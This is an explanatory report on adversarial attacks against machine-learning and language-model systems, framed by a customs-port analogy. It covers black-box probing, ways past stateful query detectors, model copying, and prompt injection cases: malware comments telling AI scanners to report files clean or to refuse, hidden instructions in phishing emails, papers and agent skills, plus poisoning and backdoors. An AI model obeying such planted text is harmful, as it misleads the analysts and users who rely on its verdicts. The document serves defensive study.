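Suppose forty ports buy the same X-ray model. The organised group spent $250,000 to learn that officers would probably not open a certain arrangement behind frozen fish. If the result holds at all forty ports, the research cost $6,250 per port. The group can also experiment where failure costs least and use the results where profits are highest.

Identical copies of a model make the same errors. Suppose forty ports each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a given packing. If they use forty models with independent errors, an average of four ports will miss it, and the chance that all forty will is 1 in 10^40. If they use copies of one model, the average is still four, but there is a 90 per cent chance that no port misses the packing and a 10 per cent chance that every port does. The average may be all that matters for accidental errors, but an attacker can keep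 trying packings until he finds one that works, then use it at all forty ports.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than these figures suggest. Papernot reports that different models often share a large part of their errors, so an attack that works on one may well work on another. However, ports may set different thresholds or hold different trading histories, so a concealment that defeats the X-ray model might not get a container past the whole system at every port. A shared model is also easier to repair, since one update can reach every port.

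### Drift and attack

Ordinary drift, such as a tile factory's switch to a denser clay, also makes a test score outdated. An attack differs from drift in that the distribution D depends on f as well as on time.

The difference matters most when the service retrains its model. If drift is slow, the service can train a new model on older inspections, test it on this month's, and expect a similar score next month. But if smugglers are responding to the model, installing a new one gives them a reason to change their loads again. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race and recommend simulating likely attacks before deployment. Simulation cannot anticipate every attack, but it should make each round harder for attackers.

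Drift also doesn't tend to hit a model's weakest point. To imitate drift, Dalvi and colleagues took filters trained on messages from the linguistics mailing list and tested them on a separate collection of 1,431 emails. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection, so a completely different source of mail did much less harm than twenty well-chosen words. The test covered only one pair of collections, though, and a sudden change in trade could do more damage.

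Retraining depends on correct labels, and the port gets those only for containers that officers open. Drift will push some contraband loads above the threshold and others below it, so officers will continue to find examples of the new kind. But a good concealment method keeps its loads below the threshold, so officers don't open them and they don't enter the next training set. Officers could look for these loads by opening unflagged containers at random, but with 500 missed loads among some 980,000 unflagged containers, they would have to open about 2,000 to expect to find one.

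## How does an attacker probe a system it cannot see into?

To hide contraband successfully, a smuggler has to learn how the model responds to different loads. Probing means learning this by sending inputs to the system, or by studying a copy or a stand-in. Most probing methods estimate something that a white-box attacker, who can see inside the model, could calculate directly, so it helps to start with that attacker.

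### With the model in hand

Anyone who has the numbers a neural network learned can calculate its gradient. For an image, this contains one figure per pixel, showing how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient in many small steps, but the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow proposed in 2014, takes only one. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, write it as

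x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the numbers the model learned in training, and J the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the error changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 if brightening the pixel raises the error and −1 if darkening it does. Every pixel's brightness then changes in that direction by the same small amount, ε.

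Such small changes work because their effects add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and changing any one pixel's brightness by 1 per cent moves the score by 0.00005. If all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by 0.5. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.005. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' network made fewer errors with heavy random noise than with small computed changes.

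### Queries that return a score

An attacker without the model can estimate the gradient by submitting an input, changing one feature, submitting it again and comparing the scores. A standard test image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take about 150,000 queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes two shortcuts. In the first, the attacker submits many randomly altered copies of the image and combines the scores into an estimated gradient. In the second, the attacker alters random squares within the image, keeps the alterations that raise the error, and moves on to smaller squares.

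### Queries that return only a label

An attacker who sees only the system's label looks for the decision boundary, where the label flips. He takes one input that the system flags and one that it accepts, and submits a blend halfway between them. The label on the blend shows which half contains the boundary. He then tests the midpoint of that half and keeps halving. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two original inputs.

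This gives him an altered input that works, but usually one that is far from the original. To get closer, he compares directions. For a direction v, the distance from the original input x to the boundary is

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·v) ≠ y,

and he can measure it with labels alone. He adjusts the direction, keeps the adjustment if the distance shrinks, and repeats.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries. Newer methods can need far fewer. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the starting direction from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries, and then adjust it in whole patches instead of pixel by pixel. They tested the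 attack on 200 photographs against a standard classifier, changing no pixel by more than 5 per cent. Within 50 queries it succeeded on 55 per cent of the photographs, against 22.5 per cent for the best earlier method. Within 1,000 queries it succeeded on 97.5 per cent, and half of those successes took 36 queries or fewer. Against commercial image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, it succeeded between 75 and 100 per cent of the time, with an average of about 20 queries.

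These figures count any wrong label as a success. The classifier had 1,000 classes to choose from, some as similar as two breeds of terrier, so a wrong label was probably easier to get than from a system with only two. Models trained to resist such attacks were harder to fool, and the most successful attack on one of them worked on 50.5 per cent of similar photographs within 1,000 queries. At the port, twenty test shipments would cost $100,000, which the organised group could afford. But whether officers open a container is a less reliable signal than a label, so the group would have to repeat each test several times.

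### How many queries are enough?

Lowd and Meek answered this question for linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes filters, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. They assumed that the attacker knows the features, has one flagged and one accepted example, and can score how undesirable each change is to him. For continuous features, they proved that he can get as close as he likes to the least undesirable change that succeeds, using a polynomial number of queries, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

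The proof depends on the fact that he only ever needs to change one feature. Suppose a bank flags a payment if

2 × (amount in thousands of dollars) − (age of account in months) − 0.5 × (hours since last payment)

is greater than 20. A fraudster wants to send $14,000 from a four-month-old account, two hours after its last payment. The total is 28 − 4 − 1 = 23, so he has to remove three points. He doesn't know the formula, but he can vary one feature at a time until the label flips. He finds that he could send $1,500 less, use an account three months older, or wait six more hours. If an older account costs him $200 a month and waiting costs $50 an hour, the options cost $1,500, $600 and $300. Waiting is cheapest, and combining it with either of the others would only raise the price.

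An attacker who knows the range to search can locate each flipping point to within 1 per cent of that range in seven queries, because each query halves the range left to search and seven halvings divide it by 128. Three features take 21 queries, and a thousand take 7,000.

Features that are either present or absent, such as the words in an email, are harder to probe. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But the attacker doesn't need to know every weight. Lowd and Meek start from an accepted message and treat each difference from the spam as a change. They undo any change the filter doesn't require, and replace two changes with one wherever the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, the final message needs at most twice the minimum number.

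They tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a list of 1,000 common words, the simulated spammer needed a median of 34 word changes and 25,000 queries to beat a naive Bayes filter. A second type of linear filter took 12 changes and 10,000 queries. In the worst case, the spammer made only 50 per cent more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a single word that flipped the label, which happened in 16.3 per cent of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent for the other filter. The filters also stayed fixed throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns today would help against a filter that is often retrained.

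### Surrogates and copies

An attacker can avoid querying the target by training a surrogate model on similar data, using the surrogate's gradients to compute attacks, and then using those attacks on the real system. This works only if the attacks transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Papernot's point that different models share many of their errors suggests that attacks should often transfer, but Alecci and colleagues object that many experiments make transfer too easy by giving attacker and victim the same data and the same kind of model. They trained 72 models on three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, using photographs from two search engines, three network designs and four ratios between the classes. In about 13,000 tests, attacks transferred much better when the surrogate and the target had the same design, and often failed almost completely when the designs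 differed. In about a quarter of the comparisons, a simple edit, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, worked better than a computed attack.

The balance of the training data also mattered. When one class made up only a fifth of the target's training images, attackers could easily pass off images of that class as the common one, but rarely the reverse. Alecci and colleagues reported this for one task, so it may not hold for others. If it does, it helps smugglers, because contraband is also rare in inspection records.

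An attacker who can send queries may get a better surrogate by copying the target. He collects inputs, records the system's answers and trains his own model on the pairs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish two measures of a copy's quality. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original. If the port's model wrongly passes packages behind frozen fish, a faithful copy that repeats the mistake would be more useful to a smuggler than a more accurate one that flags the packages. A third measure, transferability, is how many of the attacks that fool the copy also fool the original.

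Oliynyk and colleagues found 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Some methods use no real images, and the largest query budgets exceed one million. Because the set-ups differ so much, only a small fraction of the results are comparable, and the papers do not provide a reliable estimate of the effort a good copy takes. But an attacker who has a copy can experiment on it as often as he likes without the deployer noticing.

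### Testing on a bought product

Criminals get the same privacy by testing on security products they have bought, rented or stolen. Lawfare, drawing on a report by the security company SentinelOne, describes an underground market in access to such products. According to SecurityWeek, criminals have offered insiders more than $20,000 for access, and a group called Nitrogen poses as real companies to obtain licences. Cyber Daily reports that leaked records show the ransomware gang Black Basta tested against products from at least four security companies before attacking.

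Others used AVCheck, a shared testing service that let malware authors find out which commercial antivirus programs would detect a file before they released it. Dutch police called it one of the most widely used services of its kind, according to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The US Justice Department seized AVCheck and three related sites on 27 May 2025 with Dutch and Finnish help, The Hacker News (2025) reported. These cases are good evidence that criminals probe defences before they attack, but not that they compute gradients. The products they probed also combine trained models with other kinds of checks.

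### Automating the search

An attacker can now use a language model to choose what to try next. In *JevAdvBench* (2026), a collection of attacks on a model that makes decisions, a language model suggests 24 edits to a question in each round, based on the results of earlier rounds. Eleven methods used a combined 381,284 queries, while a simple search that altered individual characters used 633,022. That search had the largest query allowance, so the comparison makes it look less efficient than it is.

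*RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacking model by trial and error on the target's responses. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attacking model cut a language model's accuracy to 2 per cent within 20 queries. Training it probably takes many more queries, but an attacker with many inputs to disguise can reuse the trained model. *Claudini* (2026) uses software to search for better attacks, starting from more than 30 known white-box attacks on language models.

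Automation should help people like the casual smuggler most, because they lack the skill to run such a search themselves, but it does not lower the cost of a test shipment.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A deployer can round the scores it returns, add noise to them, or return only labels. Lee and colleagues consider this an easy way to stop attacks that rely on scores, but it does not stop attacks that use only labels. Hiding scores used to force attackers into a much longer search. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the difference is now often small, at least for image services when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Hiding scores is still sensible if the people who supply the evidence have no use for them. The port can show scores to its officers and nothing to importers.

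Rate limits work best against long searches. If a service allows each account 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 30,000 queries takes 300 days from one account, but only three days from a hundred accounts. An attack that needs 20 queries can finish on the first day. Limits therefore work much better where accounts are hard to get, or where every query involves a real container.

### Watching for runs of similar queries

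*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed comparing each new query with earlier ones, because someone searching for the boundary sends many nearly identical inputs. The detector kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading the search over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) instead compares short fingerprints of inputs from all users. It stopped every attack its designers tested. Blacklight clears its records daily, and its designers estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each clearing.

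Feng and colleagues then showed that the detector's refusals help the attacker. By seeing which queries the system rejects, he can learn how different two inputs must be to avoid rejection, and then choose queries that are at least that different. Against Blacklight on small images, this raised one standard attack's success rate from zero to 99 per cent, with an average of 1,540 queries. Across the four detectors they tested, the extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 at commercial prices. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, which bans accounts, ordinary attacks succeeded with between 2 and 21 accounts.

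Making the detector stricter did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, its false positives rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of ordinary images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. Honest users also send inputs that resemble one another, such as consecutive frames from a security camera, and these look much like an attacker's queries.

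*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) therefore recommends analysing whole sequences of queries instead of comparing pairs. Lee and colleagues do this by checking whether the scores show a pattern over time, because an attacker, unlike a camera, chooses each query in response to the last answer. Their detector withstood Feng and colleagues' method and caught all the attack sequences in the main tests, with a false positive rate of at most 6 per cent. But that rate could mean 60 false alarms for every 1,000 honest sequences, which is a lot if each one leads to a ban.

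A detector that catches an older attack may still miss the next one. In 2026 Liu and colleagues added random noise to their queries and completely avoided detection by Blacklight, while their attack succeeded on about 42 per cent of images within 100 queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that testers can reliably measure the trade-off between security and ordinary accuracy only if the attacker in the test adapts to the defence. Detection is still worth having because it makes careless probing harder and gives investigators a record, but it cannot reveal experiments on a surrogate or a bought product.

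### An attack on Gmail's malware screening

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of probing against a working security system. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission.

Gmail can't practically run every malware scanner on every attachment, so it first checks for known malware, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. A neural network called Magika does part of this sorting. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another kind of file, the PDF may go to the wrong scanner. Nasr and colleagues therefore attacked Magika rather than the scanners.

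Google had published Magika as open-source software, so they had full knowledge of the model without stealing it. They guessed that Gmail used the same version and sent a few files through Gmail to check.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that matter most, tries new values for them, keeps the best and repeats. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes misled Magika 90 per cent of the time. Some of those changes would have broken the files, so Nasr and colleagues then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. On seven common formats, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90 per cent, and with more changes they always succeeded.

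The 90 per cent figure is for Magika alone. To test the whole system, the researchers took one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, altered it and removed the ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail also uses file names to choose a scanner. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim might have had to add ".pdf" back to the name. The test shows that the attack can work from end to end, but not how often.

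### What secrecy can buy

Nasr and colleagues then tested what Gmail would gain by using a private model. When they retrained Magika from a different random starting point, attacks built on one surrogate and limited to ten bytes succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. But attackers could recover most of the loss by training more surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Changing the network's design also gave only temporary protection. So did changing which bytes it read, because attackers could send test files to work out which bytes mattered.

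They also tried training the private model on attacked files. Training it on files with ten changed bytes cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, and with fifteen changed bytes its accuracy fell below 90 per cent. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still evaded the model.

The fix that worked uses a secret key to scramble each file before it reaches the private model. Software scrambles each block of 16 bytes with a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. The model learns from scrambled files, and attackers without the key cannot predict how a change to the original will look after scrambling. Even attackers who trained 512 surrogates with different keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. One round of scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file and has little effect on accuracy.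 Google now uses this version in Gmail.

This gives a trained model something close to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The earlier secrets failed because attackers could build enough surrogate models to imitate the likely alternatives, but there are far too many possible keys for that. This key is harder to replace than a cipher key, though, because replacing it means training a new model.

The key also protects only against attacks prepared elsewhere. If an insider leaks both the key and the model, the white-box attack works again, and Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker could still succeed with enough queries to the live system. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can also fool it by changing many bytes at random. Nasr and colleagues do not know whether the method would work on harder tasks. File types differ so much that a model can still tell them apart after scrambling,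 but scrambling might hide the difference between a pallet of tiles and a pallet of tiles with cocaine inside.

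## How does hostile text mislead a language model that reads it?

Scrambling works for Gmail's file sorter because the sorter doesn't need to interpret a file's contents. A language model that summarises a customs declaration needs the words intact, so the port cannot scramble them first. This exposes the model to prompt injection, which an attacker can carry out without gradients, a surrogate model or a long series of queries.

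Researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives inside a file, an email or a web page, and direct when the attacker types it into the system as its user.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

Software at the port joins the customs service's instruction and the importer's declaration into a single sequence, then splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model writes its summary one token at a time. At each step it computes

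P(next token | s, d, w),

the probability of each possible next token, given the service's instruction s, the declaration d, and the words w that it has already written. The declaration has to affect these probabilities, since a summary that ignored it would be useless. But the model processes the tokens in s and d in the same way. Nothing in the calculation allows d to supply facts while preventing it from changing the task.

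Developers try to create a boundary by putting special markers around each part and training the model to prioritize the deployer's instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow planted text, but the model only learns this priority from examples, and no separate program enforces it. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a malware survey for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes the same ambiguity in malware analysis. The model receives the analyst's question together with the file's contents and may mistake a sentence in the file for an instruction.

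A language model has no separate channel for data, as a database does. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name separately. If the name contains a command, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it.

Deleting every instruction from the material would not work either, because legitimate documents contain many of them. A declaration might include instructions to keep the fish below −18 °C or to phone a broker on arrival. The officer may need to know both, so the model has to work out whom each instruction is for.

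Planted text can also affect a language model more than spammers' innocent words could affect a filter. Each of those words could shift the filter's total only by a fixed amount, but one passage can change how a language model interprets all the others. A single sentence presenting the next ten pages as a harmless training exercise might be enough to mislead the model, however incriminating those pages are.

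Attackers plant text to change the verdict, make the model refuse or stop, use up its computing resources, or divert it from its task. A changed verdict is the hardest to notice because it looks like any other result. A refusal leaves an obvious gap, and a model that runs short of resources may return a late or incomplete analysis.

### Changing the verdict

In early June 2025 someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a passage in the code that told any language model analysing it to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator and report that it had found no malware. When Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the passage and carried on with the analysis.

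Nobody has established who wrote Skynet or why. The program seemed half finished, and it printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to an attacker. Check Point Research suggests that the author may have had a practical purpose, been curious, or wanted to make a statement. Skynet is good evidence that somebody had the idea, but it may not have been a serious attempt to get malware past a scanner.

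Check Point Research considered Skynet the first attempt of its kind, but Fetterman considers FRUITSHELL the first. FRUITSHELL is a short script that lets an attacker control a victim's computer remotely, and Google's threat researchers had reported it in real use. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, says that the file needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code for doing that. Over the following 15 months, the same comment turned up word for word in nine other scripts, which Fetterman attributes to at least four actors. Copying a comment takes no effort, so the reuse shows that the idea spread but not that it worked.

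The FRUITSHELL comment relies on both an instruction and a false description, and a perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop only the instruction. The model would still have to judge whether the description is true, as it would with a smuggler's declaration that lists cocaine as ceramic tiles. In both cases it needs something to check the claim against, which for FRUITSHELL is the rest of the script.

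Such a check helped in a test by the security company Zscaler, which had found a fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site told AI agents to treat it as the authoritative site. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two of the 26 models Zscaler tried judged the fake site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none did. The port's summariser could similarly compare a declaration with the importer's past shipments, provided that the smuggler had not also written those records.

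### Making the model refuse

Developers train language models to decline certain dangerous requests. An attacker can exploit this by putting such a request in a file. A model that reads the file may then refuse to continue, even though the analyst asked for nothing dangerous.

*GuardBreaker*, published by the Slovak security company ESET in September 2026, describes an apparent attempt by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, to mislead a language model. The group used a script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine, and a comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment had no effect when the script ran, and the working code downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to deliver other malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that UAC-0099 typically attacks the transport and energy sectors. The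 group has also handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET infers from the comment's text that it was meant to make an AI scanner stop before reaching the malicious code. The inference is convincing because the comment has no other plausible use, and because in other recent attacks the same group checked whether the victim's computer was running tools that malware analysts use. It is less clear that the group knew its target used an AI scanner, since adding the comment just in case would have taken almost no effort. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that no public report names a model or product that the trick defeated.

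Other attackers tried this before UAC-0099. The June 2026 Schneier on Security post *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes an analysis of spyware that began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and passages about nuclear and biological weapons. The analysis warns that a badly designed scanner might refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before it got to the malware. Ordinary static detection, which looks for suspicious patterns in a file without running it, still worked. ESET describes similar text in malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software. In the same campaign, the security company StepSecurity found an instruction to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean, so these attackers were apparently also trying to change the verdict.

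As with containers that get no score, the attacker's gain depends on what the system does next. If a scanner blocks a file only when the model's answer contains the word "malicious", a refusal will probably let the file through. If the scanner escalates refusals, the comment draws attention to a file that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

This attack also creates a conflict between two kinds of safety, because refusing at the first mention of a forbidden subject makes a model harder for its own users to misuse but also lets an outsider stop it by mentioning that subject. An analysis model needs to distinguish describing a dangerous request from carrying it out. A supplier that tests only whether its model refuses often enough would not discover that it refuses too readily when the request is part of the evidence.

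### Exhausting or distracting the model

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. An attacker can try to fill the window with filler text so that the malicious part falls outside it. ESET mentions a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, whose main file repeated a short, friendly phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script.

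If such a phrase takes five tokens, 40,000 copies take 200,000. A scanner whose model accepts 200,000 tokens might then cut the file off just before the harmful code. A model with a larger context window could read the whole file, but the deployer would pay for the padding. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, reading 10,000 such files would cost $6,000, or 60 cents each, while an attacker can generate them for almost nothing.

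The padding does not have to contain an instruction, so a model that never obeyed planted text could still run out of room. But such padding is easy to spot, since few legitimate programs repeat one phrase 40,000 times. A more careful attacker could use varied, plausible text and a slightly unusual file structure. ESET suggests that scanners might truncate such files or parse only part of them. Attackers could also cause delays by steering an AI agent towards actions that need a person's approval. At the port, a gang could submit declarations that all require an officer's decision, much as it might flood the officers with suspicious-looking containers.

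### Text that people do not see

An attacker who leaves an instruction in plain view in a code comment is relying on people not to open the file. People do read emails and scientific papers, so there the attacker usually has to put the instruction where software will find it but the reader won't. This is possible because programs that extract text from a document often collect more than appears on the screen. For example, many of them extract white letters on a white background, which a person can't see.

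*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The visible text of the email gave the recipient a password-protected attachment and its password, a combination that is difficult for email scanners to handle. Opening the attachment would have led to malware or stolen credentials. The email also contained hidden text aimed at AI assistants, which could make them describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. A recipient who had ignored the original email might then open it because the assistant recommended it.

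The email came from a public-sector domain, had the same sender and recipient address, and carried a trusted rating from a spam filter. Barracuda lists four common ways to hide such instructions: comments in a web page's code, styling that makes text invisible, characters with no width, and Base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. It also describes an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a fake task to change a supplier's payment details, and a CV with instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate ten out of ten. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the email campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which a named assistant or screening tool followed the instructions.

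Scientists have used the same trick on one another. Journals and conferences ask researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers have a language model do it, often against the rules. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 papers posted online before formal publication. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The instructions, in white or extremely small type, were for AI systems to give favourable reviews or not to mention weaknesses.

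One author said the paper should be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda defended hiding the instructions as a way to catch lazy reviewers who used AI. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. Someone who only wanted to catch a reviewer could have asked the model to include an unusual but neutral word, which would identify an AI-written review without making it more favourable.

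The manuscripts are unusually clear evidence of intent, because the authors' names are on the papers and anyone can look for the hidden text. Seventeen is a small number among the many thousands of papers researchers post every month, though a search for obvious English phrases would miss subtler wording. Nikkei did not establish that any of the instructions changed a real review. The attempts still show that people with no criminal background and a lot to lose will try to manipulate an AI reader when a decision matters to them.

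### When the evidence consists of instructions

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability to an AI agent, such as filling in customs forms. Users download skills from public collections, as they do with phone apps, and attackers upload malicious ones. In February 2026, *From Automation to Infection* reported that VirusTotal had detected hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, within a few days. These skills delivered programs that steal information or give an attacker remote access.

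VirusTotal uses a language model to analyse whole skills. Separating instructions from evidence is particularly hard here, because the evidence consists largely of instructions. The analyser has to read commands addressed to another model and judge what would happen if that model obeyed them, without obeying any itself. It can't treat every command as suspicious, because honest skills also consist mostly of commands. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a test of how agents respond to hostile text in skills, using 202 pairs of attacks and tasks. Some of the attacks are obviously malicious. Others are harmful only in a particular context and are placed among legitimate instructions, where an analyser would probably have more trouble recognising them.

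In October, VirusTotal published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), an analysis of 35,878 skills. This is the largest collection in any of these cases, but the figure counts skills examined, not attacks found. A skill can also hide instructions from a reviewer without giving the reviewer any. For example, it may present itself as a calculator while its script quietly connects to an attacker's server. Such a skill tries to deceive whoever inspects it, but contains no prompt injection against the analyser.

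Skill scanners provide the clearest evidence that working products can fail. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm's researchers found several ways past Cisco's scanner, then got past scanning on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of skills. These tests show that attackers could get malicious skills through, but not how often planted text would be the reason, because a scanner can miss a malicious skill without following any planted instruction.

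### How common and how successful are these attacks?

Fetterman gives the best count so far of malware that carries text for AI analysers. Talos confirmed four families, with 84 distinct samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. This is a tiny fraction of the malware that security companies collect, but it is a minimum, because Talos could count only the samples that it received and that its searches detected. For example, a false description in ordinary language would be hard to tell from a normal comment.

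Few of the samples in such a collection may ever reach a victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a different and much broader class of malware with some link to AI. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that only 12 of its 405 samples, or 3 per cent, reached real customers' computers. By Unit 42's own account, the samples included programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. The endpoint records also ended in June 2025, before most of the known attacks on AI analysers. The 3 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many of those attacks reach victims, but it is a reason not to treat 84 samples as 84 attacks on victims.

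In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs, and others did worse. The best techniques were found in real malware and did much better than Skynet, which failed on two models. The 35 per cent figure doesn't measure how often malware gets past a company's defences, because an ordinary virus scan may still catch a file that misleads the model.

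An average of 35 per cent could also describe different situations. If every run had an independent 35 per cent chance of going wrong, a deployer could analyse each file three times, and all three runs would go wrong only about 4 per cent of the time (0.35³). If the text always worked on some models and never on others, repeating the analysis with a vulnerable model would not help. Zscaler's other test suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. Mascellino reports that four of the 26 models paid for a $3 licence key when a fake page of software documentation instructed AI agents to buy it.

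A search for suspicious phrases can find a planted comment that was copied word for word, but a model may be able to decode text that the search would miss, such as the invisible characters and Base64 strings in Barracuda's list. The search can also miss plain text, because the same meaning can be worded in thousands of ways. Fetterman's argument that planted text is always detectable, because it has to be in plain text for the model to read, is therefore true of copied comments but less reassuring for encoded or reworded text. How well detectors and other defences perform in tests depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to them.

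Hostile text can now do worse than mislead an officer with a wrong verdict. An analyser that can run the file it is examining may infect the system it was supposed to protect. Check Point Research pointed out in 2025 that some analysts already let a language model run commands on a computer while it examined malware. *AI security tools can be manipulated into running malware, researchers warn* (Sandle, 2026) describes research called Friendly Fire, which demonstrated the danger of this.

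Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products, including Check Point, ESET, Cisco, Barracuda and Zscaler. They benefit when customers worry about a new threat, which may lead them to publicise crude or unsuccessful attempts. They have less reason to announce that an attacker fooled their own scanner, and a customer whose scanner wrongly passed a file may never find out. The lack of a publicly confirmed victim is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Other researchers can read the planted text and judge the attacker's intent themselves, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own collections and tests to estimate how often attacks occur and succeed, so the companies' interests matter more for those estimates.

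## How are the data behind an analysis corrupted?

A smuggler can try to fool a port's AI system by hiding cocaine behind frozen fish or planting a line of text in a declaration. He can also poison the system's data, which changes the system itself before his shipment arrives. The port has at least five places where he could try this.

| What the attacker corrupts | What he must control | How the harm reaches the officer |
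|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Some of the scans, files or web pages that developers collect | The model learns a false pattern and applies it to later containers |
| Labels | Whoever records the right answer, such as an inspector | Contraband enters the next training set as ordinary cargo |
| A pre-trained model | A supplier, or an account from which developers download models | The customs service builds its system on a model that already contains a hidden rule |
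| User feedback | Enough accounts or staff to send misleading corrections | The next adjustment moves scores in the attacker's favour |
| Retrieved documents | A web page, or a file in the collection that the system searches | The summariser repeats the false text |

A false document can mislead the summariser from the time the system indexes it until the customs service removes it. Poisoned training data take effect only when somebody trains a model on them, but the effect can remain after the data are deleted.

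Feedback can come from outsiders as well as staff. Suppose the port lets importers dispute an inspection, and treats any complaint left unanswered for a month as proof of a false alarm. A gang with a dozen front companies could file hundreds of complaints, and any that went unanswered would be counted as false alarms in the next retraining.

### Broad degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning attacks on classifiers by their effects. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at nearly everything, as the dictionary emails did to SpamBayes, so users tend to notice it. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it for any input that contains the trigger.

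An attacker can cause a targeted error with very few false labels. The port opens about 20,000 containers a year. Suppose 200 of them held frozen fish from one region, and ten of those contained cocaine. If a bribed inspector handled those ten and recorded them as clean, he would falsify 0.05 per cent of the year's labels, but the recorded rate of contraband in this fish would fall from 5 per cent to zero. A test on held-out inspections would probably miss the problem, because the test labels come from the same records and a model that reproduced the inspector's errors would score well.

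The gang could plant a backdoor by stacking the pallets in those ten containers in an unusual pattern. The next model might then learn to treat any container with that pattern as ordinary cargo, whatever it holds. It would still catch smugglers who stacked their pallets normally, so its test score would stay high.
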